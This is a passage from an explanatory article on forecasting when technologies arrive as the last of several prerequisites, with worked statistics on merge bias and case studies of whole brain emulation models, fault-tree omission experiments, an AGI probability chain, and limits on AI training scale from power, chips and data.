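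Correlation also removes most of the merge bias. The expected date of the pair falls from 2064 to 2060.3, because the second prerequisite is now rarely late unless the first is late too. For the three prerequisites due in 2050, a correlation of 0.8 between each pair raises the chance that all are ready by 2050 from 12.5% to 35%. Although correlation can make a forecaster surer which prerequisite will come last, it makes the overall date slightly less certain. For the pair, the standard deviation of that date rises from 17 years to 20, because the two prerequisites are now more likely to be both very early or both very late.

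When the two prerequisites compete for the same researchers, progress on one can delay the other. If this gives their dates a correlation of −0.5, the chance that the one with the later forecast arrives last drops to 72%.

Records of real projects show that the durations of different steps are correlated. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, model each duration as the product of a factor common to the whole project and a factor specific to the step. They used two groups of past projects to test the usual assumption that steps are independent. In a group of five, three of the total times fell in the most extreme 1% at one end or the other of what independent steps would produce. In a group of nine, deadlines set to be met with 90% probability would have been missed eight times, mainly because the original estimates were consistently too optimistic. The test added up the times of all the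 steps, as if one followed another, so merge bias did not contribute to these failures.

### When one date is much less certain

Suppose prerequisite A is forecast for 2050 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and B for 2045 with a standard deviation of 30 years. B comes last in about 43% of cases, so A is the more likely bottleneck. But B has a 12% chance of arriving after 2080 and A has practically none, so B accounts for nearly every case in which the technology arrives after 2080.

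The likelier bottleneck depends on the date of the assessment. In 2026 the better guess is A, but if the technology still doesn't exist in 2060, there is a 95% chance that B is missing. The Project Management Institute's guide *Schedule risk analysis simplified* warns planners against modelling only the longest paths, because a shorter but riskier path can be the most likely to delay the project.

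The long delays also dominate the average. The expected overall date is 2060, ten years after the later forecast, even though A will almost certainly arrive within ten years of 2050.

### Where effort saves the most time

It is tempting to treat the criticality index as a ranking of where to spend money. It does have an exact meaning of this kind, but a narrow one. Kučera and Zimmermann state the rule for their rover, and for arrival dates it reads

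$$\frac{\partial E[T]}{\partial \mu_i} = P(i \text{ comes last})$$

where $T$ is the date of the whole. Bringing A forward by a small amount saves 57% of that amount on average, and bringing B forward saves 43%. The rule holds only for small changes. If A comes forward by 20 years, the expected date improves by about 9 years and not by 11, because A's index falls along the way as B takes over.

The rule also assumes that effort moves a date without changing its spread. Suppose a programme replaces B's search for a new discovery with routine engineering. B's forecast stays at 2045, but its standard deviation falls from 30 years to 10. The expected date of the whole then moves from 2060 to 2052. This is a larger gain than advancing A by ten years would give, even though B had the lower index. The gain comes from ruling out B's longest delays. A better forecast of B would not have this effect,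 because it would not change when B arrives.

Speeding up a step with a high index can also save little time if the step is already short. Assembly in the five-step project has an index of 100%, but it takes only three years, so halving it saves a year and a half. Halving the average time for the stain saves about 2.1 years, and halving it for the neuron model saves about 1.8, even though both have lower indices. The index also leaves out cost. The practical way to compare two programmes is to change the durations as each programme would, run the simulation again, and divide the years saved by the programme's cost.

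### What substitutes change

PERT had no place for substitutes, because every step in a PERT network has to happen. In technology there is often more than one way to meet a need, and then the earlier of two dates counts. The earlier and the later date always add up to the same total as the two dates themselves, so Clark's formula covers this case as well:

$$E[\min(T_1,T_2)] = \mu_1 + \mu_2 - E[\max(T_1,T_2)]$$

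If either of two independent routes is enough to reach a capability, and each is forecast for 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, the capability arrives on average in 2044.4. A forecast of 2050 would therefore be too pessimistic, which is the opposite of the bias when every step is required.

Suppose one of the three prerequisites due in 2050 gains a substitute of this kind. The expected overall date improves only from 2058.5 to 2056.6, because the other two prerequisites can still be late. The one with the substitute now has a 17% chance of coming last, down from 33%, and the other two have 42% each. If each of the three gains an independent substitute, the expected overall date falls to 2051.3 and merge bias almost disappears.

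Having a second route to a capability helps much less when both routes depend on the same earlier advance. If the dates of the two routes have a correlation of 0.8, having both brings the capability forward by 2.5 years on average, compared with 5.6 years if the dates were uncorrelated. The alternative routes to brain emulation have this weakness because they all depend on the same neuroscience.

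## Which prerequisite do models of whole brain emulation put last?

Sandberg's 2014 model predicts when brain emulation will arrive. For each of the model's 100,000 random scenarios, Sandberg also recorded whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrived last. The share of scenarios in which a prerequisite arrives last is its criticality index. In the main version of the model, this is 56% for hardware, 35% for neuroscience and 8% for scanning. These shares depend heavily on which historical data about computers go into the model, even when the predicted date hardly changes.

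### How the model builds a scenario

The hardware date depends on three random draws. The first is the level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels, from large functional modules (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). A level 4 model tracks which neurons fire. A level 5 model also tracks voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron, which takes about 10,000 times as much computing power. Nobody knows which level is enough. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, but two participants thought coarser models might do and two suggested level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Sandberg therefore centres this draw on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level.

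The second draw is the money available for computers, which ranges from $1 million to $1 billion. He spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion. Half of all projects have less than about $32 million.

The third is the future price of computing. He fits an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to historical data on computing power per dollar. To represent uncertainty about the curve, he picks data points at random, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve to each such sample. If $M(t)$ is the computing power that a dollar buys in year $t$, $B$ is the budget and $C$ is the power needed to run one emulation in real time, hardware arrives when

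$$M(T_{\text{hardware}}) \times B = C$$

If the curve levels off too low, this never happens.

Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, at some point within 30 years, when exploratory work on small samples gives way to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. The time scanning then takes is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years, a guess based on projects such as the mapping of the human genome. The model turns negative draws into positive ones, which raises the average to 11.7 years. If the starting dates are spread evenly over the 30 years, scanning arrives on average around 2041. For neuroscience, which here means the ability to turn a scan into a working model, the standard deviation is 30 years.

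Suppose computers become good enough in 2058 and research starts in 2027. Scanning takes 14 years and neuroscience takes 25, so they are ready in 2041 and 2052. Hardware comes last, so emulation arrives in 2058. If neuroscience had taken 40 years instead, it would come last and emulation would arrive in 2067. Starting the research later would delay scanning and neuroscience but not hardware, so the assumption that work begins within 30 years makes hardware more likely to come last.

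### Similar dates, different bottlenecks

The first versions of the paper used computing data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. The current version uses data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, and an appendix replaces the S-curve with a pure exponential, which never levels off.

| | Koh and Magee data, S-curve | Nordhaus data, S-curve | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
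| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Scenarios in which it never arrives | 20% | 51% | none |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | generally |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |

The median date moves by only five years between the first two versions, but the most likely bottleneck changes from hardware to neuroscience. Sandberg writes that other data and other curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is reasonable for the date in these two versions, but a funder choosing between computer hardware and neuroscience would draw opposite conclusions from them. The predicted dates for hardware and neuroscience overlap so much that a moderate change to the hardware curve is enough to change which one probably comes last.

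Like the medians, the shares in the last three rows must apply only to scenarios in which emulation arrives, because in the Nordhaus version hardware fails in 51% of scenarios but counts as last in only 32%. If we include the failures, which are all due to missing hardware in the model, hardware is the obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios with the Koh and Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data, so the bottleneck is the same with both datasets. In the Nordhaus version, then, neuroscience is the best guess for the last prerequisite if emulation arrives, and hardware for what would prevent it from arriving.

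Leaving out the scenarios that fail also helps to explain why the version that is more pessimistic about computers has the earlier median. By 2100, the median Nordhaus curve gives roughly a trillionth as much computing power per dollar as the median Koh and Magee curve. Many scenarios that need fine detail therefore fail, and the median covers only the easier ones that remain. When every scenario is counted, the Koh and Magee version gives a 60% chance of emulation by 2080. The Nordhaus version gives 37% by 2074 and never exceeds 49%, so it has no overall median date.

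The 2064 median comes from version 1.2 of Sandberg's 2014 paper, not from the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap's dates cover only computer hardware, and they vary with the emulation's level of detail and the price trend. For a level 5 emulation on a $1 million machine, Sandberg and Bostrom give 2033 if supercomputers keep improving at their past rate and 2068 if progress follows the slower trend for ordinary computers. Crediting the 2064 median to the roadmap would make one author's guesses look like the finding of an expert workshop.

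### Will computing stop getting cheaper?

The economist Robin Hanson liked the model but objected to the S-curve. In the version he discussed, the cost of computing approaches an absolute floor by about 2040, so in many scenarios emulation never becomes affordable. Hanson accepted that progress could slow down and that physics sets limits. But he found it very implausible that computing a mind would always cost more on factory-made machines than in brains grown in wombs, when biology looks far from the best possible design. He also objected that a project's budget never grows in the model, as if economic growth would stop too.

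Sandberg concedes in an appendix that physical limits need not imply a minimum price, since a rich enough civilisation may be able to afford vast resources. Yet when he replaces the S-curve with a pure exponential, which has no price floor, the median moves 51 years later. The exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing, whereas the S-curve reflects the faster progress after 2000, and the slower growth outweighs the missing floor. The appendix therefore doesn't really test Hanson's objection, which would require keeping the recent pace and dropping only the floor. Sandberg didn't run that version because a forecaster who chooses where the fast period begins can get nearly any rate of progress. He does say that a faster exponential would meet the hardware requirement earlier, so the date would depend more on scanning and neuroscience. If Hanson is right about the floor and progress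 stays fast, the case for hardware as the bottleneck is therefore weaker.

The appendix keeps the same budget. Under the roadmap's price trends, a budget ten times larger would make the hardware available 3.7 to 6.4 years sooner. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow tenfold, so ordinary growth would make little difference while prices are still falling. It would matter much more once prices stop falling, because a growing budget could then change some scenarios from "never" to "late".

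Sandberg's budget range now looks low. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the cost of the largest AI training runs at $100 million to $1 billion, and only a third of Sandberg's scenarios have a budget of at least $100 million. Raising the typical budget from $32 million to $1 billion would make the hardware available about six to ten years earlier. That may be enough to change which prerequisite most often comes last.

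### The prerequisite without a reference class

Sandberg says that readers should take his predictions "with a great deal of salt", and calls the shares for the three bottlenecks highly model-dependent. His guess for neuroscience has the least support. Forecasters usually estimate how long a project will take from similar past projects, its *reference class*. Scanning has one, because other fields have scaled up a measuring technique from small samples to large ones. For interpreting scans, Sandberg thinks the reference class "will become apparent too late to be useful", because researchers will learn what kind of problem it is only when they are well into it. The work could turn out to be comparable to software projects if it is mostly image recognition, or to much slower laboratory work if each type of synapse requires years of experiments. Sandberg suggests that splitting the problem into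 smaller parts might remove some of the uncertainty.

He also assumes that the problem has a solution. If brains are not computable, or if scans cannot capture the relevant data, emulation will never arrive, but he leaves this possibility out because he sees no way to estimate its probability. In the model, hardware is therefore the only prerequisite that can fail permanently, which skews the figures of 65% and 67% towards hardware. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Sandberg still named the interpretation of tissue scans as a challenge in his talk there. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe inferring function directly from structure as unsolved.

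Other simplifications shift the hardware date, some earlier and some later. In most scenarios an emulation uses far more energy than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production. The model ignores the cost of that energy, so some of its early dates are probably too early. It also requires the emulation to run in real time. A project willing to run one at a tenth of normal speed would need a tenth of the computing power and could start about four to six years sooner on the roadmap's trends. The model also leaves out feedback between scanning and neuroscience, although progress in each would probably speed up the other.

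Hardware and neuroscience are less separate than they appear from the shares, because how much computing an emulation needs depends on how brains work, which neuroscientists have to find out. On the faster of the roadmap's two price trends, a $1 million computer can run a level 4 emulation in 2019, level 5 in 2033 and level 6 in 2044. If a project had been planning for level 5 and neuroscientists showed that level 4 was enough, its hardware date would come forward by 14 years, or by 26 years on the slower trend, without any improvement in computers.

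### Other ways of dividing the work

Sandberg and Bostrom don't say which of their twenty capabilities will come last, but several of their judgements suggest it won't be hardware. The capabilities they think most need support are also the ones they found hardest to forecast, and all are in scanning and translation, the step that turns a scan into a model. In 2008 they thought image processing and interpretation were holding up the field more than a shortage of scans was.

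They also considered what would happen if large investors arrived. Extra money can fairly easily buy more computers or microscopes, but it does less to close gaps in the understanding of neurons. A surge of funding would therefore speed up hardware and scanning more than neuroscience, making neuroscience more likely to come last. Sandberg's later model has no such effect, because its budget pays only for computers.

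*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) divides the task into four technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment. The fourth is an unlikely bottleneck if the roadmap's estimates are roughly right, because a realistic body and a convincing environment would together need less than a thousandth of the computing power that a level 4 emulation needs.

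Eth and colleagues named two factors as the most uncertain, the development of tiny probes that could collect large amounts of data inside a living brain and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. The second could affect how people develop and use the technology, but it isn't a technical prerequisite. They built four scenarios from these factors and judged the most likely to be one in which people achieve emulation and use it for moderately cooperative ends. Their horizon was 2063, almost the same as Sandberg's median, but the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well below 50%.

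Eth and colleagues' concern about probes seems to conflict with Sandberg's model, where scanning comes last in only 8% of scenarios. Part of the difference may be in how they label the same work. Probes in a living brain would supply evidence about how neurons behave, and Sandberg counts the experiments needed to interpret a scan as neuroscience. If the probes were late, the delay could count as late neuroscience in his model, while Eth and colleagues might call it late scanning. A more recent forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), divides the problem into scanning the brain and modelling how neurons function, and finds it unclear which would be the bottleneck.

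### How much warning would there be?

If hardware comes last, people should have some warning of human brain emulation. Researchers would already know how to scan a brain and turn the scan into a model, and they could emulate small brains before computers were good enough for human ones. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much earlier animal emulations would arrive, assuming that computing needs grow with the number of synapses. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one. A macaque has 14% as many, so the gap would be three to five years. Both gaps would be longer if computers improved more slowly.

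If neuroscience is the last prerequisite to arrive, there may be very little warning. Computers and scanners could be ready for decades before anyone knew how to interpret a scan. Sandberg notes that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after society had stopped paying attention to a field that seemed to be making no progress. An emulated mouse might still come first, but researchers could try a human brain without waiting for better computers. Sandberg thinks adapting to emulation could take decades of effort, and neuroscience, the hardest prerequisite to forecast, could leave the least time for it.

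The last prerequisite also affects how many emulations could run at the start. Sandberg calculated how many human emulations $1 million would buy when the technology arrives. If hardware is last, the money buys at most one, and possibly as little as a thousandth of one, because the project has only just become able to afford its first. If neuroscience or scanning is last, computers will have kept getting cheaper, and the first success could quickly lead to thousands of copies or more. In the most extreme quarter of the results, $1 million buys several billion. Sandberg questions how seriously to take such cases, and one good reason for doubt is that, at the upper end of his 90% range for 2100, a dollar buys more computing than 300 kilograms of matter could perform at the Bremermann limit, a theoretical maximum set by physics.

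If scanning were the last prerequisite to arrive, computers and models would be ready but scans would be scarce, so a large population of emulations might all be copies of a few people.

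## What if the real bottleneck is not on the list?

Polling more people can reduce random error, but no number of forecasts for the listed prerequisites will give a date for one that nobody listed. Random error can move the overall date either way, but omitting a prerequisite can never make it later, because the overall date is when the last prerequisite arrives. If most forecasts of brain emulation cover only part of its network of prerequisites, as Alstott argues, their dates probably tend to be too early for this reason alone.

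In the earlier example, three independent prerequisites are each expected in 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the last arrives on average in about 2058.5. But the technology might also need a fourth, equally uncertain prerequisite that the forecaster missed.

| Expected date of the missing prerequisite | Expected date of the technology | Error from leaving it out | Chance that it comes last |
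|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2058.5 | under a month | 1% |
| 2050 | 2060.3 | 1.8 years | 25% |
| 2060 | 2064.3 | 5.8 years | 55% |
| 2070 | 2071.2 | 12.7 years | 82% |

Better research on the listed prerequisites can make the forecast error larger. Suppose it confirms 2050 for all three and cuts their standard deviations to one year. Merge bias shrinks with the uncertainty, so the forecast based on the list moves from 2058.5 to about 2051. If the missing prerequisite is due in 2060, the technology's real expected date moves only from 2064 to 2061. The error grows from six years to ten, even though the forecaster has more reason to feel confident.

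Radiology is a real example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that by 2023 US regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but radiologists were in short supply. The paper quotes a developer of such software, who said outsiders had overlooked that radiologists can recognise a rare condition after seeing one example, that they spend much of their time talking to other doctors, and that each hospital keeps its data locked away. A more accurate forecast of image recognition would not have uncovered any of these obstacles.

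### The car that won't start

People are bad at noticing that a list is incomplete, even when told that it probably is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone read that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

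Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column of the table shows what the total for "all other problems" would then have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree. The figures come from the researchers' later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
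|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share in one case and 28% in the other. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% in the first of the two student groups with a pruned tree.

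The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But there were only 29 mechanics, so the difference could be chance, and they still gave that category only half of what it should have had.

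A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged the car less likely to fail to start. This finding matters more for timelines, because a technology forecaster with a short list may likewise underestimate the total risk of delay, as well as attribute it to the wrong causes.

These people may not have forgotten the missing causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations. People may fail to think of causes they can't see (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Ambiguity would be the least harmful for technology forecasts, because a forecaster who counts an unlisted problem under "neuroscience" and allows time for it may still get the date about right.

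### Listing the parts of a task

One obvious remedy is to make people list more of the parts before they estimate. Psychologists have tried this on the *planning fallacy*, which the paper *Backward planning* describes as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. Moher reports that Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people give longer, less biased estimates after "unpacking" a task into its steps.

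Later results are less encouraging. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to unpack a to-do list or take a different survey, and did not find that unpacking reduced the planning fallacy. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty is *aleatory*, meaning that it comes from chance events such as a late delivery rather than from missing knowledge. Carney left for future work the question of whether the longer estimates were closer to actual completion times.

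If Carney's result is right, unpacking may do least for the prerequisites where forecasters most need help. For example, uncertainty about how to turn a brain scan into a working model comes mostly from missing knowledge. Forgotten steps also affect technology timelines differently from everyday tasks. When one person does five chores in a row, each forgotten chore adds its full duration. But a forgotten prerequisite that researchers can work on in parallel adds time only if it finishes after the others, so a forecaster who adds a few years for every new item will often overcorrect.

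### Ten steps and a tiny answer

A long list can also produce a forecast that is far too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set the cost limit at $25 an hour. They estimate the chance of each of ten steps, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the results.

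| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
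| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that such a framework "is almost fated to produce low odds". If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%, and at 70% each it is under 3%. They say the answer would be unfair if it ignored alternative routes, or if it used the chance of each step taken alone instead of its chance once the earlier steps have succeeded.

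The second mistake can change the answer enormously. Suppose ten steps each have a 50% chance of being complete by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are complete is 0.1%. Now suppose that the date of step $i$ is

$$T_i = 2050 + C + E_i$$

where $C$ is a delay that affects every step, such as a funding cut, and $E_i$ affects only that step. All eleven delays follow the same normal distribution around zero and are independent of one another. Every step is complete by 2050 only if $-C$ is at least as large as all ten values of $E_i$. Since $-C$ has the same distribution as the others, it is the largest of the eleven numbers one time in eleven. The chance is therefore 9%, about ninety times the figure for independent steps. A forecaster who conditions correctly gets the same answer by multiplication:

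$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The tenth step has a 50% chance on its own but a 91% chance once the other nine are complete, because nine successes are strong evidence that the common delay is small. Few people would intuitively raise their estimate that far.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition their estimates. For instance, they assume that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also argue that some dependence runs the other way, since governments that see AGI coming would be more likely to regulate it or go to war over it. This is a fair point, and it means later steps need not always become more likely. Their 46% estimate for chips and power is easier to question. Running costs are most likely to fall below $25 an hour if AGI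 needs little computing, and in that case the world also needs fewer chips. If the estimate doesn't allow enough for this, it is too low.

They say they worded the steps broadly enough to cover many designs. The learning step, for example, could succeed through realistic simulations, huge collections of recorded human work, or many robots that pool their experience. If those were the only routes and were independent, a 16% chance for each would give the 40% in the table. Their one firm commitment is that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

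Their answer depends on the individual estimates as well as the format. If all five of the social and political steps were certain, the product would still be only 1.1%. The running-cost step lowers the answer more than any other, but removing it would raise the product only to 2.5%. Anyone who puts the chance at 10% or more therefore has to dispute several of the ten estimates, not just the multiplication. For the running-cost step, they estimate that running a human-level AGI on 2023 hardware might cost about $1 million an hour, based on how much computing they think a human brain does, but they acknowledge that other researchers' estimates of the computing needed are many orders of magnitude lower.

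All ten steps share the 2043 deadline, so nobody can properly score the forecasts for them in October 2026. Even in 2043, the scores may differ little. If transformative AGI has not arrived, a forecaster who said 0.4% will have a Brier score only 0.01 better than one who said 10%. Early successes in particular fields are weak evidence too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite slow progress on self-driving cars as a reason for caution about algorithms, but they also write that they would not be surprised if the cars succeeded commercially this decade.

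### Looking for what is missing

A list that starts from current research tends to contain whatever laboratories already work on. Working backwards from the finished technology is more likely to expose a gap. For brain emulation, a forecaster would start with something the emulation must do, such as recall a childhood memory, and ask what that requires. They would then ask what each requirement needs in turn, until every chain of requirements ends in something that already exists. At each level, the forecaster can check for missing items by asking whether the thing above would work if everything listed below it existed.

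Some gaps will remain, so the list should include an entry for "other" with its own probability and date. Suppose the forecaster with three prerequisites due in 2050 thinks there is a 40% chance that the list lacks one, and that a missing one would arrive around 2070, give or take 10 years. The expected date of the technology then moves from 2058.5 to about 2063.5. "Other" becomes the most likely bottleneck, with a 33% chance compared with 22% for each named prerequisite.

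The fault-tree results suggest that people's first estimate for "other" will be too low. The students gave it about a third of what it should have had, and the mechanics about half. But the experimenters had deliberately removed half the named branches from those trees, so tripling the entry on a carefully researched list would probably be too much. The forecaster should also allow for an unlisted route to the technology. If that route avoids the late prerequisites, the technology would arrive earlier than the list implies.

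People outside the project can help most if they write their own lists before seeing the existing one. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of how many prerequisites everyone has missed, using the method biologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches. If an insider lists 12 prerequisites and an outsider lists 10, with 8 in common, the insider found 80% of the outsider's list, so the full number is about 12/0.8 = 15. Together they have named 14, which leaves about one missing. With only 5 in common, the estimate would be 24, with about seven missing from both lists. The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every prerequisite is equally easy to think of. Two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low, so an outsider from a different field is more useful than a second insider.

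## Did the predicted limits on AI scaling turn out to be the real ones?

AI models have improved partly because developers train them with more and more computing power, which is called *scaling*. In 2024 the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That growth needs electricity, chips and training data, and any of these could run short. Some forecasts of which will run short first gave dates that have already passed, so they provide an earlier test of bottleneck forecasting than brain emulation can. Forecasters mostly listed the right candidates, but they have been much less reliable about the order in which the shortages would come and when.

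### Four limits in one unit

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, examines four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (delays in passing signals within and between chips). To compare these limits, it converts each into the largest training run it would allow in 2030, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). GPT-4 probably took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and the trend of fourfold annual growth would reach $2\times10^{29}$ in 2030. The smallest of the four limits is the bottleneck, because no run can exceed it. For a run slightly too large, that constraint would be the last to be lifted.

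Epoch estimated that US data centres had a power capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW) and could reach 90 GW by 2030, with uses other than AI taking 60 GW. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which would give that run about 8 GW. Epoch estimated that a run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 6 GW by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.

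For chips, Epoch expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The constraints it named were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. For data, it used a rule that a model with $N$ parameters (adjustable numbers) learns most efficiently from $D = 20N$ tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so the largest run is

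$$C = 6ND = 0.3D^2$$

The size of the run depends on the square of the amount of data, $D$, so a fiftyfold uncertainty about $D$ becomes a more than two-thousandfold uncertainty about the size of the run. Latency matters because each batch of data must wait for the previous one. Larger models take longer per batch, and beyond some size a run can't finish within nine months, however many chips it has.

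| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP (80% range) | Midpoint of the range | Chance that it is the smallest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ | $2\times10^{29}$ | 59% |
| Chips | $1\times10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ | $7\times10^{29}$ | 23% |
| Data | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ | $3.5\times10^{30}$ | 17% |
| Latency | $3\times10^{30}$ to $1\times10^{32}$ | $1.7\times10^{31}$ | under 1% |

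Only the ranges come from Epoch. The midpoints are calculated on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's own median for chips is $9\times10^{29}$, slightly higher than the midpoint. The chances come from treating each range as a bell curve on that scale and the four limits as independent.

Epoch ranked power as the tightest limit and chips as the second tightest. Its ranges imply about a 60% chance that power is the bottleneck and about an 80% chance that either power or chips is. The midpoint for data is 17 times higher than the midpoint for power, but data still has a 17% chance of being the bottleneck because its range is so wide. The limits are also somewhat correlated. Epoch assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production. If the two limits themselves had that correlation, the chance that power is tighter than chips would rise from 70% to 77%.

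Epoch concluded that a run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would likely be feasible, which is about the midpoint of its range for power alone. Because of merge bias, the chance that all four limits would allow it would be only about a third if they were independent. Correlation between the limits raises that chance, and Epoch chose conservative estimates of supply, but "likely" still seems a little too confident for ranges this wide.

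### The text that was supposed to run out

The oldest of these forecasts concerns data. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text exists, projected how much developers would use each year, and calculated when use would reach the available supply. Training datasets for language models were doubling about every 16 months, while the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages, was growing by only 4% or 5% a year. The same group revised the forecast two years later (Epoch AI, *Will we run out of data?*).

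| Forecast | Estimated stock | Central date of exhaustion | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | mid-2024 | 2023 to 2025 (90%) |
| 2022, text of any quality | 740 trillion words | 2032 | 2028 to 2039 (90%) |
| 2024, usable public text | 300 trillion tokens, or about 240 trillion words | 2028 | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The 2022 dates in the table come from extrapolating the past growth of datasets. A second projection, based on expected computing power, gave almost the same date for high-quality text but 2040 for all text.

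Two findings changed the forecast for high-quality text. Researchers showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Others found that a model can go through the same text several times without much loss, which added another factor of two to five. Because use grows exponentially, even errors this large move the date by only a few years. If datasets double every $d$ months, a stock $k$ times larger lasts longer by

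$$\Delta t = d \log_2 k$$

With $d$ at 16 months and $k$ between 10 and 25, the delay is four and a half to six years, slightly longer than the actual four-year revision, from 2024 to 2028.

The 2022 forecast correctly predicted demand for training text but underestimated the supply. By 2024 the largest known datasets held about 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words. Developers had passed the central estimate of the stock roughly when the forecast said they would, but they had not run out of text. The revised date of 2028 lies well outside the original 90% range. Villalobos and colleagues had listed better filtering and more efficient use of data among the reasons they might be wrong, but their range covered barely two years and evidently made little allowance for either.

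Some of developers' choices brought the projected shortage closer, and others delayed it. Many developers now *overtrain*, using a smaller model and more data than the efficiency rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, fivefold overtraining would exhaust the public text in 2027 and hundredfold overtraining in 2025. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B about tenfold. But developers also found new sources of data. OpenAI signed licensing agreements with publishers including The Atlantic and Vox Media, and Meta used synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, to improve Llama 3.1 at tasks such as using software tools. Private messages and closed social networks could add more text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated in the 2024 revision that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would seriously violate people's privacy.

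It's too early to score the revised forecast, because the range of years it predicts began only this year. In PBS News' *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecast's researchers, still described data as a serious bottleneck after the revision.

### Chips and power since 2024

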